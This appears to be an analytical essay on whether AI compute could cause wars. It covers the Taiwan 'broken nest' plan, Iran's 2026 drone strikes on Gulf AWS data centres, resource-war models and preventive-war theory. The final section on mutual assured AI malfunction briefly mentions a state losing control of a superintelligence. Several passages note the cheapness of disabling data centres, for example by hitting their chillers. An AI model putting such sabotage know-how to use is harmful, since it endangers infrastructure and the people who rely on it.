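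Under the "broken nest" plan, Taiwan and the United States would prepare to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The name comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs can remain whole beneath a broken nest. An automatic mechanism might carry out the threat, so that China could not hope the two governments would change their minds. The United States would also plan to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan would prepare to fire missiles at Chinese chip factories, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States and its allies would stop chip exports to China. The precedent is Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded.

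The destruction of TSMC is only one part of McKinney and Harris's package of punishments, which also includes armed resistance in Taiwan and possible nuclear weapons for Japan, South Korea and Australia. They say no single punishment would be enough. They also want the United States to reassure China by restating that it does not plan to support Taiwanese independence.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, so the plan would weaken the defence it is meant to support. It argues for an embargo instead, which would deny China the chips without ruining Taiwan's economy. It also points out that a signal can require sacrifice without being effective.

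Blowing up the factories would take little away from an invader that could not run them anyway. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that nobody needed to destroy TSMC, because its factories could not produce without foreign equipment. Destroying them would mostly hurt Taiwan's chance of rebuilding its economy if it survived the war, so China might not believe that Taiwan would do it. McKinney and Harris admit that credibility is the main challenge, but reply that the threat to destroy the factories would still be easier to believe than an American promise to risk a war with China.

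### Taking the chips away from a rival

These arguments are about capture, but a factory that an invader could not use might still be worth attacking to deny it to a rival. In that case, it would not matter how much of the factory survived or whether the attacker could run it. Meierding found almost no wars fought to seize oil, but she lists the American-led war against Iraq in 1991 as a possible case of fighting to stop one state from gaining control of too much of the world's supply.

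Suppose China would lose 20 and the United States 60 from a long stoppage at TSMC. China would be worse off in absolute terms but would gain 40 relative to the United States. That would appeal only to a government that cares a great deal about its rival's losses, and it would still have to weigh what else it would lose by attacking. If China learned to make more of its own chips, it might lose only 10 by denying TSMC's chips to the United States.

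The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's efforts to do without TSMC would make no sense if Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted Taiwan for its chip factories. The efforts are persuasive evidence that China does not aim to capture the factories. But they are also consistent with expecting a war, because a government that expected one over Taiwan for any reason would want to stop depending on factories that the war would close.

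A blockade could eventually shut the factories down without bombing them, by cutting off their power, because Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy. The United States already practises denial without force by controlling chip exports. Destroying the factories, as the "broken nest" strategy proposes, would be a violent version of the same policy.

Stopping Taiwan's chip production would benefit China less than the concentration of production suggests, because the United States would still host roughly seven times as much AI compute, and China would have to rely on Huawei's chips to close the gap. A stoppage would slow the growth of the American lead without removing it. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind might still find that worthwhile, but it would then be fighting a preventive war rather than trying to gain the factories.

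### Motives that have nothing to do with chips

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. In June 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded, President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to discourage an invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Beijing has long treated unification as part of China's national revival, and Xi has tied his legacy to unification.

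McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, attribute China's growing assertiveness mainly to two other changes. China used to lack the means for a swift and decisive conquest, but its forces have become much stronger, so it would lose less by invading. Waiting has also become less attractive to Beijing as more people in Taiwan see themselves as Taiwanese and reject union with China.

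The record does not support some critics' conclusion that nationalism makes such calculations irrelevant because China's leaders would invade whatever the consequences. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that Taiwan could stay in American hands for a hundred years, and that he would not want it back at once because it was "not wantable". McKinney and Harris add that Chinese leaders have other goals that a war could ruin, including economic growth and stability at home. The prospect of losing Taiwan's chips can therefore be another reason to wait, even though gaining them was never the main reason to attack.

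If China wanted Taiwan mainly for the chip factories, its interest should fade as its own chip industry improves. There is no sign of this so far. In May 2026, while China was still trying to replace foreign chips, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned Trump that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

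## Location and unequal endowments, and the attacks on Gulf data centres

Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the narrowest point of the strait, and China has no factory that can match TSMC's best. A valuable resource may be more dangerous when it is near a border and the neighbouring country has nothing comparable than when it is far inland or both countries have similar resources. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) develops a theory of this kind for oil and tests it on disputes since the Second World War. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026 were the first chance to see whether anything similar holds for compute.

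### A game about a border

The model has two countries, A and B, on a line with a border between them. Each may have an oilfield somewhere on its own side. If they fight, the border moves an unpredictable distance in either direction, and each oilfield goes to whichever country holds the ground afterwards. War also harms or benefits each government in other ways, such as through casualties or popularity at home, and these effects change over time. Either government can start a war alone, so peace lasts only if both prefer it.

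What B can expect to gain in oil from a war is

(chance that the border moves past A's oil × value of A's oil) − (chance that it moves past B's oil × value of B's oil)

Any oil that one country wins in a war is lost by the other, so one country's expected gain in oil equals the other's expected loss. Suppose only country A has oil, its field is worth 100, and a war has a 30 per cent chance of moving the border so that the field ends up in country B. B then expects to gain 30 and A expects to lose 30.

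This makes B keener to fight and A more reluctant, but the two changes usually do not cancel out. Suppose that without oil each government has a 5 per cent chance of preferring war in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 10 per cent. Oil might raise B's chance to 20 per cent and lower A's to 1 per cent. The chance of war is then 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or about 21 per cent. The total rises because A's chance could fall by at most 5 percentage points, while B's could rise by much more.

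The distance between oil and the border matters because a war is more likely to move the border by 20 kilometres than by 200. Oil deep inside a country will probably still belong to that country after a war, so it gives a neighbour little reason to start one.

If both countries have oil, the difference in their fields' distances from the border matters most. If two equally valuable fields are equally far from the border, each country has as much to lose as to win, so the expected gain is zero and both behave as if neither had oil. If country A's field is at the border and country B's is far inland, B has much more to win than to lose.

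The game does not allow A to pay B to keep the peace. It also assumes that captured oil is as useful to the winner as it was to the loser.

### Disputes near oilfields

Caselli and colleagues tested the model on pairs of neighbouring countries from 1946 onwards. They measured how far each country's oilfields were from the shared border and checked whether the pair had a militarised dispute each year, meaning a threat, display or use of force between states. They also gave each country its own baseline (country fixed effects), much as Hsiang's team did for climate and conflict, so that they would not mistake a country's general tendency to get into disputes for an effect of its oil.

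| Oil in the two countries | Risk of a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither has oil | 3.1% |
| Only one has oil, at the border | 10.8% |
| Both have oil, at very unequal distances from the border | 8% |
| Both have oil, at equal distances | 3.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Neighbours that both had oil, with fields equally far from the border, had hardly more disputes than neighbours without any. The game predicts this, but few other theories of oil and war would. If oil simply made countries fight, pairs with two producers should have at least as many disputes as pairs with one.

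When only one country has oil, the estimated risk falls with its distance from the border, d, in kilometres. It roughly follows this curve:

yearly risk in per cent = 2.26 + 8.54 × e^(−d/100)

At the border the exponential term is 1, so the risk is 10.8 per cent. At 100 kilometres the term is 0.37 and the risk is 5.4 per cent. At 200 kilometres the term is 0.14 and the risk is 3.4 per cent, close to the risk for neighbours with no oil. The exponential shape is a modelling choice, so the finding that risk falls with distance is more reliable than the exact figure at any given distance.

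These percentages refer to militarised disputes, most of which end without war and many of which consist of a threat or a border incident. The full model explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in disputes, and oil alone explains less, because that figure includes the countries' baselines. A low figure is normal for events this rare and does not mean that oil has no effect, but it does make the location of oilfields a poor guide to which neighbours will clash next year.

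Country baselines also do not account for factors specific to one pair of countries. For example, an oilfield near a border may lie in a region that the two governments would dispute even without the oil.

Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, the best-known oil invasion since 1945, fits the model badly. Both countries had large oilfields near their shared border, and one field, Rumaila, crossed it, so under the model their oil should have added little to the risk of war. A single case cannot refute a claim about averages, but geographic data leave out Iraq's debts and its quarrel with Kuwait over the price of oil.

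The curve can't be used to calculate a data centre's risk from its distance, because it describes how governments behaved around oilfields. Unlike an oilfield, a data centre may be useless to a captor. Its owner is also often a foreign company that can build the next one elsewhere, so the game has more than two players. Large AI data centres are only a few years old, so there is no record from which to estimate a new curve. At most, the directions of the effects might carry over, so that compute would be more dangerous when it is unequally distributed and when it is close.

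### What Iran hit

War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, and Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged that morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the attacks the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

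RUSI judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because the drones can easily hit a building that large and Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely. It attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. But Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon declined to comment on that statement.

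Iran's account of what happened in Bahrain is weak evidence, because a country loses nothing by taking credit for an accident and makes its weapons look better. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft sites, and that Microsoft denied any hits or outages.

A second strike in Bahrain is harder to attribute to chance. On 31 March Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American technology companies. The next day a drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

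On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data centre in Tehran that belonged to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah.

### The stated reasons and the likely ones

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said the sites supported US military and intelligence work. Iranian state media said the US military was using AI on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The US military did use Claude in the war, and Claude does run on Amazon's cloud.

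It is much less clear that any of this work ran in the Gulf. Georgia Tech cites researchers at *Just Security*, who noted that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless they get special permission. The researchers knew of no such permission for the Gulf. RUSI thinks Iran is highly unlikely to have known what the military ran at these sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on the military explanation. It argues that Washington made hosting the data centres a "loyalty test" for Gulf states and then gave the centres a military use as well.

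RUSI suggests other motives for Iran's strikes on data centres. The strikes damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt companies that the American stock market depends on, and make civilians feel the war when their banking apps stop working. Iran could expect all of these effects without knowing what was on the servers, so they seem more likely motives than destroying a particular military system.

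A simpler explanation, from Georgia Tech, is that Iran may have hit data centres because they were easy targets. They are large and fragile, and had no air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and of those that got through, some hit airports and hotels and only four hit data centres.

### Six months of losses

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region on the same day, and customers who had planned for the loss of only one zone went offline. Abuwasel lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing company Careem among those that reported outages.

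The machines did not all have to burn. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out fires.

On 15 September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Its whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, confirms that customers in both countries lost data permanently. Most had already restored operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment and promised news about reopening in the coming months.

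Abuwasel points out that some customers may have had no legal way to keep a distant backup. Many governments require public data to stay within their borders, and they apply the same rule to contractors who want government work. Laws meant to give a country control over its data can therefore leave every copy within range of the same attack.

Amazon suffered little. Its share price rose about 3 per cent after the March strikes, and it plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. Relative to their size, the host countries and customers suffered more than Amazon did.

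### An attack with nothing to take

Judged only by location and endowments, the attacks appear to fit the theory. The Emirates are among the most attractive places in the world to build AI data centres, while none of the six big cloud providers offered AI chips in Iran in the 2023 census. Only the Gulf separates the two countries, and Iran attacked the Emirates.

But Iran gained no computing power and did not try to. In the model, a country fights to own the resource, whereas these attacks aimed to deny it to others, in a war that had already begun for other reasons. Iran would presumably have fired at the Emirates even if they had contained no data centres, because of the American bases there.

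The strikes may not have damaged much AI compute either. The same census found no AI chips for rent in any Emirati cloud region, and the services that failed were mostly banking, payments and transport. The strikes are better evidence of the vulnerability of data centres in general than of a contest over AI.

Denial also undermines the reasoning behind the model's main result. Suppose two neighbours each have a data centre worth 10, equally close to the border. If captured machines worked perfectly, each country would have as much to win as to lose, and the possible gain and loss would cancel out. If an attacker can only wreck the machines, neither country has anything to win. The outcome then depends on how much each wants to hurt the other and how much it fears the same in return.

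Inequality could still be dangerous under these conditions, though for a different reason. A country with few data centres has less to fear from retaliation against them, so it can attack its neighbour's more freely. This describes Iran only in part. The missile strike on Bank Sepah's data centre showed that Iran also had data centres to lose, but its enemies were already bombing it, so the threat of losing one more target is unlikely to have restrained it.

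CSIS has suggested that data centres will tie the United States to the Gulf's security as oil did. American ownership did not protect the sites Iran attacked, and Iran said it attacked them because they supported the US military. Such ties may still deter a country at peace with the United States, because such a country has much more reason to avoid provoking it than one already at war with it.

### Drones, missiles and cyberattack

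Distance protects an oilfield from capture because an army has to take and hold the ground in between. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the weakening of military power with distance the "loss of strength gradient". An attacker who only wants to stop an enemy from using a site can strike it with drones without holding any ground, so the important thing is whether the site is within range.

Abu Dhabi is between 200 and 250 kilometres from the Iranian mainland. On the curve for oil, almost no extra risk remains at that distance. Estimates of the Shahed's range start at about 1,000 kilometres, so moving a data centre another 300 kilometres away would give the defenders more time but would not put it out of reach. At roughly 180 kilometres an hour, a Shahed needs about 80 minutes to fly 240 kilometres and more than five hours to fly 1,000. A ballistic missile covers the shorter distance in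 a few minutes.

Denying an opponent the use of a data centre also costs little compared with the value of what is destroyed. A Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a giant data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, at $7.6 billion. A thousand drones at the higher price would cost $50 million, less than 1 per cent of that. The attacker does not need to reach the chips, since the cooling units and generators usually stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Most governments, however, would lose far more from retaliation than they spent on the drones.

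Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, out of range of drones launched from any rival's territory. Only a few countries have missiles that could reach it, and using them would risk nuclear war. But an attacker can move its drones closer before launching them. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them into Russia and attacked several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

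A cyberattack can deny an enemy the use of its data or computers from any distance, without explosives. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre with links to the Russian military. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that China and Russia may try to sabotage AI data centres or steal from them. Theft over a network is the nearest thing to capturing compute from afar, because a trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets much of what the compute produced. But the thief doesn't get the chips, so it needs its own to run the model, and the victim still has the original.

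Some forms of spying still require the attacker to be close to the machines. Many data centres rent space to several companies, so a hostile tenant could enter legitimately and tamper with a neighbour's equipment. Lawfare advises AI companies to find out who else is in a building, and warns that choosing a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could cost far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves. A data centre thousands of kilometres from any enemy may therefore be less safe from this kind of attack than one near a hostile border with a single careful tenant.

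### Gulf AI plans after the attacks

The attacks have affected the design of the UAE's planned data centres more than its commitment to building them. Its main project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus under G42, with Stargate UAE as the first gigawatt. Officials originally planned a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), they are now likely to spread the data centres across the country. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

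In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

Splitting a data-centre campus into several sites reduces the chance of losing all its capacity, but not necessarily the average loss. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of a crippling attack, one 5-gigawatt campus and five 1-gigawatt sites both lose half a gigawatt on average. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten with one campus to one in 100,000 with five sites. The benefit would be smaller in a real war, because an enemy that attacks one site will probably attack the others. Five sites also need five sets of air defences.

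Companies have mostly stayed in the Gulf. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a June forum said the big technology companies "aren't going to walk away". The speakers have an interest in saying so, but Amazon's decision to replace its damaged equipment also suggests that companies plan to stay. The Gulf still has the cheap energy and ready capital that attracted them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* nevertheless predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

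G42 told Reuters in September that work was progressing as planned. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, enough for about 250,000 H100-equivalents, were due to start running by the end of 2026. Epoch AI had also expected them by December, but based that forecast on the state of the buildings in November 2025, before the war. People familiar with the plans said the first phase would go ahead with some added protection, while the rest would probably move to other sites. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. A long delay would probably hurt more than the cost, since speed is much of what attracts developers to the Emirates.

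## Depletion, growth and fast shifts in power

An oilfield's distance from a border rarely changes, but its value changes as people pump the oil. The world's stock of AI chips is growing rapidly. Changes like these can lead to war if a resource becomes valuable enough to invade for, or if a country that expects to grow weaker decides to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### Buying a resource or invading for it

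*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models two countries, one that owns the whole stock of an exhaustible resource such as oil and one that has none. Each period, the country without the resource decides how much to spend on its army, and then whether to buy the resource or invade. If it invades, it gets a share of the remaining stock that depends on the size of its army, and the fighting destroys the rest.

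In the simplest version, an army of a certain size captures everything and a smaller one captures nothing. The poor country then consumes the same amount of the resource whether it buys or conquers, so

gain from invading instead of buying = all future payments for the resource − cost of the army

The temptation to invade therefore rises and falls with the import bill. As the stock runs down, the price rises and the quantity sold falls. Whether the bill grows or shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one per cent. If elasticity is below 1, demand is inelastic, and the bill grows because buyers cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises. If it is above 1, demand is elastic and the bill shrinks.

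Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that put the elasticity of demand for oil between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. When demand is inelastic, the poor country in their model wants a larger army as the stock shrinks.

### How the value of a stock changes with its size

Suppose the elasticity is a constant, e. Buyers then want the quantity

Q = k × p^(−e)

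where p is the price and k reflects how much demand there is. Solving for the price gives p = (k/Q)^(1/e). The value of the stock is price times quantity:

value = p × Q = k^(1/e) × Q^(1 − 1/e)

So value is proportional to Q^(1 − 1/e). If e is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and halving the stock doubles its value. If e is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the stock cuts its value to 71 per cent of what it was.

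| Size of stock | Value if e = 0.5 | Value if e = 1 | Value if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 71 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 141 |
| 400 | 25 | 100 | 200 |

Value here means the total buyers would pay, so a smaller stock can be worth more. The formula cannot hold for very small stocks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the last few barrels would be worth more than the whole world could pay, and importers would switch to another fuel long before that. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a substitute technology would change their results. Synthetic nitrogen was such a substitute for Chilean nitrates.

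### Competing sellers and state control

Who sells the resource also matters. If demand is inelastic and many small companies in the resource-rich country compete to sell it, each sale brings closer the point at which the remaining stock is worth invading for. No single company's sales make a noticeable difference, so none of them holds back.

If the companies expect an invasion in ten years, each will try to sell everything before then, which would leave nothing to capture in the tenth year. The poor country would therefore do better to invade in the ninth, but the companies would expect this and sell out before then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so war comes at once, provided the invader could capture a large enough share of the stock. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If companies can pump only so fast, war comes later, and they pump at full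 capacity until it does. This happens however terrible the war would be for the rich country, because no company can prevent it alone.

A government that controls all sales can slow extraction and offer the poor country terms good enough to keep the peace. It will always make such an offer if a war would be disastrous for it.

But state control can also cause a war that competing companies would have avoided. The selling government cannot commit to offering good terms next year. It will offer them only if the poor country could otherwise invade, so the poor country has to maintain an army even in peacetime. Each offer has to leave the poor country as well off as an invasion would, so the seller indirectly pays for the army that threatens it. If the seller would lose more from these offers than from a war, it lets the war happen.

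Acemoglu and colleagues' main historical example is the War of the Pacific (1879–84), in which Chile defeated Bolivia and Peru and took nitrate-rich deserts. Parts of it fit their theory well. British farmers kept buying nitrates when the price rose, so demand was inelastic. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue from guano, another fertiliser, and in 1872 to regulate the industry together. The failure of these agreements helped bring on the war. Afterwards, nitrates provided about 48 per cent of the Chilean government's revenue.

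The War of the Pacific is a poor test of the claim about depletion. Nitrates became worth fighting over because farmers and explosives makers had found uses for them, not because they were running out. Chile was still the world's main supplier decades later. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the quadrupling of Peru's military spending between 1852 and 1858 as evidence that rising prices led to arming. But Peru owned deposits rather than wanting someone else's, and the increase came twenty years before the war.

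### Growing stocks and the demand for AI

Oil reserves shrink as they are used, but the stock of compute is growing because manufacturers add chips faster than old ones wear out or become obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues did not study a growing resource, so applying their reasoning to compute extends their model. Under this extension, growth makes compute less tempting to an attacker if demand is inelastic and more tempting if it is elastic. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in a year and nothing else changed, its total value would fall by 60 per cent with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 58 per cent with an elasticity of 2.

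One of their own results also suggests this. They find that when demand is elastic, the poor country attacks only if the initial stock is above a certain size. A stock that started below that size and kept growing might eventually pass it.

The reasoning about sellers applies less well to compute. A company that fears an invasion can sell its oil early, but it cannot sell next year's computing time this year. Buyers, however, can stockpile hardware. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected American limits on it.

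Researchers have begun to estimate the elasticity of demand for AI services, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, so Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared these offers to hold the model's quality constant. When one company's price was 1 per cent lower, it sold between 1.08 and 1.11 per cent more tokens.

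Some of those tokens were taken from competitors selling the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably do not raise total spending in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because companies may need years to work out how to use AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, although hobbyists switch quickly to cheaper models.

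A sale in the summer of 2026 shows how different the two kinds of elasticity can be. OpenAI heavily discounted two of its models for under three weeks, and daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. (The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use, which also requires an elasticity above 1.) But most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. Customers were very sensitive to the price of one product compared with another, but this is little evidence of how much AI they would buy if all of it became cheaper.

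Long-run figures suggest that demand is far more elastic, but a simple calculation from them wrongly credits all the growth in purchases to lower prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the quality-adjusted price of AI on OpenRouter falls by about 70 per cent a year. Revenue there grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year on sale, so customers bought about 40 times as much (12 / 0.3), which gives an elasticity of about 3. But models also became able to do new kinds of work during the year, and OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers.

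*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that demand is elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, had the opposite impression. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Khazarian sees tokens becoming a commodity, and that cheaper tokens had not produced a rush of demand for the best models.

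On the best evidence, then, the short-run elasticity for the whole market is below 1, and nobody has a good estimate for the long run. These figures are all for tokens rather than chips, and more efficient software lets one chip produce more tokens. Growth in demand may affect an attacker's incentives more than elasticity does. If better models keep making people want more AI, the total value of compute can rise as the stock grows, even when demand is inelastic.

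### The memory shortage of 2026

Supply can fall short even while the stock of chips is growing fast. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting too little capacity to meet demand in both 2026 and 2027. Memory is one of the bottlenecks, because AI chips, phones and computers all need it and a new memory factory takes years to build.

The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent. Total spending on phones would then rise by about 11 per cent (1.29 × 0.86 = 1.11). Part of the price rise occurs because cheap phones are disappearing from the market, so these figures only roughly illustrate inelastic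 demand.

AI companies have coped with the shortage by outbidding other buyers and signing long contracts. An attacker also has little time to profit from a shortage that lasts a few years, since new factories would bring the price down again.

### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

Scarce or not, compute is hard to capture. A country that is falling behind could have a different reason to fight.

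War destroys things that both sides want, so both could usually do better by agreeing on the division a war would probably produce. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why sensible governments may still fail to agree. They may hide their strength or bluff about their willingness to fight. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it later.

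Preventive war is a case of the second kind. A rising country can promise to be generous when it is strong, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. On Fearon's account, the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once the other country is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Such a war can start even if both governments understand each other perfectly and neither wants to fight.

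*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that such a war becomes possible when the coming shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. Suppose two countries divide 100 a year between them. A war would permanently reduce this to 80 a year, all of which would go to the winner. The declining country has a 60 per cent chance of winning this year and a lower chance from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year to it on average.

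| | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Declining country's chance of winning from next year | 40% | 30% |
| What the rising country could then get by fighting, per year | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.7 × 80 = 56 |
| Most that peace can leave the declining country, per year | 52 | 44 |
| What the declining country gets by fighting now, per year | 48 | 48 |
| Better choice for the declining country | Peace | War |

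The rising country could try to prevent war by handing over the whole 100 this year. The declining country would then get 52 more this year than by fighting, but after the large shift it would get 4 less every year than if it had fought. The gain makes up for 13 years of those losses, so a government that cares about the more distant future would still fight.

If a war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both governments are patient, the declining country fights when

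shift in the chance of winning > d / (1 − d)

In this model, if a preventive war would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides have (d), the shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points to justify it. At 50 per cent the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift justifies a war that would destroy half or more. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably be that destructive.

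The First World War is Fearon's main example. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep getting stronger and that Russia would then push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

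### Could a lead in compute shift power that fast?

A lead in compute would create this problem only if it changed the balance of power greatly and suddenly. More chips let a country train better models and run more of them, but its companies and armed forces need time to put those models to use. If the advantage builds over decades, each year's shift is small compared with the losses from a war, and the two countries can adjust their bargain as they go.

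Powell makes a related point about bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. Each concession makes the other side stronger and able to demand more, but this need not lead to war as long as each one changes the balance only slightly. The danger is a single concession that shifts the balance sharply, such as giving up the only mountain pass an invader could use. Countries can usually bargain over chips by degrees, because chips can be sold or withheld in any quantity and one more rarely makes much difference.

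Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be such a jump. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race to build it and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one country succeeds. The first country to build it might be able to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them, and no earlier promise would bind it. Export controls could increase the danger, because the country falling behind would see its decline as deliberately caused by its rival.

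The essay's argument depends on the leader staying ahead long enough to use its advantage, but commercial leads in AI are short. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. The knowledge a developer carries into its next model lasts longer, losing roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year. If AI systems can greatly speed up the design of their successors, a short lead could widen. Sales data cannot settle whether that would happen, because customers can switch to a rival's model when the leader has done nothing to stop that rival.

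A rising country can sometimes avoid a preventive war by sharing the source of its strength. Fearon gives the example of classical balance-of-power diplomacy. When a state gained territory, others expected it to let its rivals make gains too, and sometimes it did. The United States could in principle sell China enough chips to keep the gap between them from growing. But chips, unlike territory, need replacing within a few years, and the seller could stop selling at any time, so this kind of compensation would bring back the commitment problem it was meant to solve.

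### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals could prevent a sudden jump in power by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any country that tries to dominate others through AI to face sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because they expect retaliation.

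AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that rivals would have reason to act whether or not a country's superintelligence project went as planned. The country could threaten its rivals if it kept control of the superintelligence, and could endanger everyone if it lost control.

Sabotage is appealing because it destroys much less than war. If it destroyed only 2 per cent of what was at stake, and reliably stopped the shift in power, a shift of just over 2 percentage points would be enough to make it worthwhile under Powell's condition. His model concerns wars that settle a dispute for good, so the number is only illustrative. Still, the lower destruction makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, and suggests that countries would find many more occasions to carry out sabotage.

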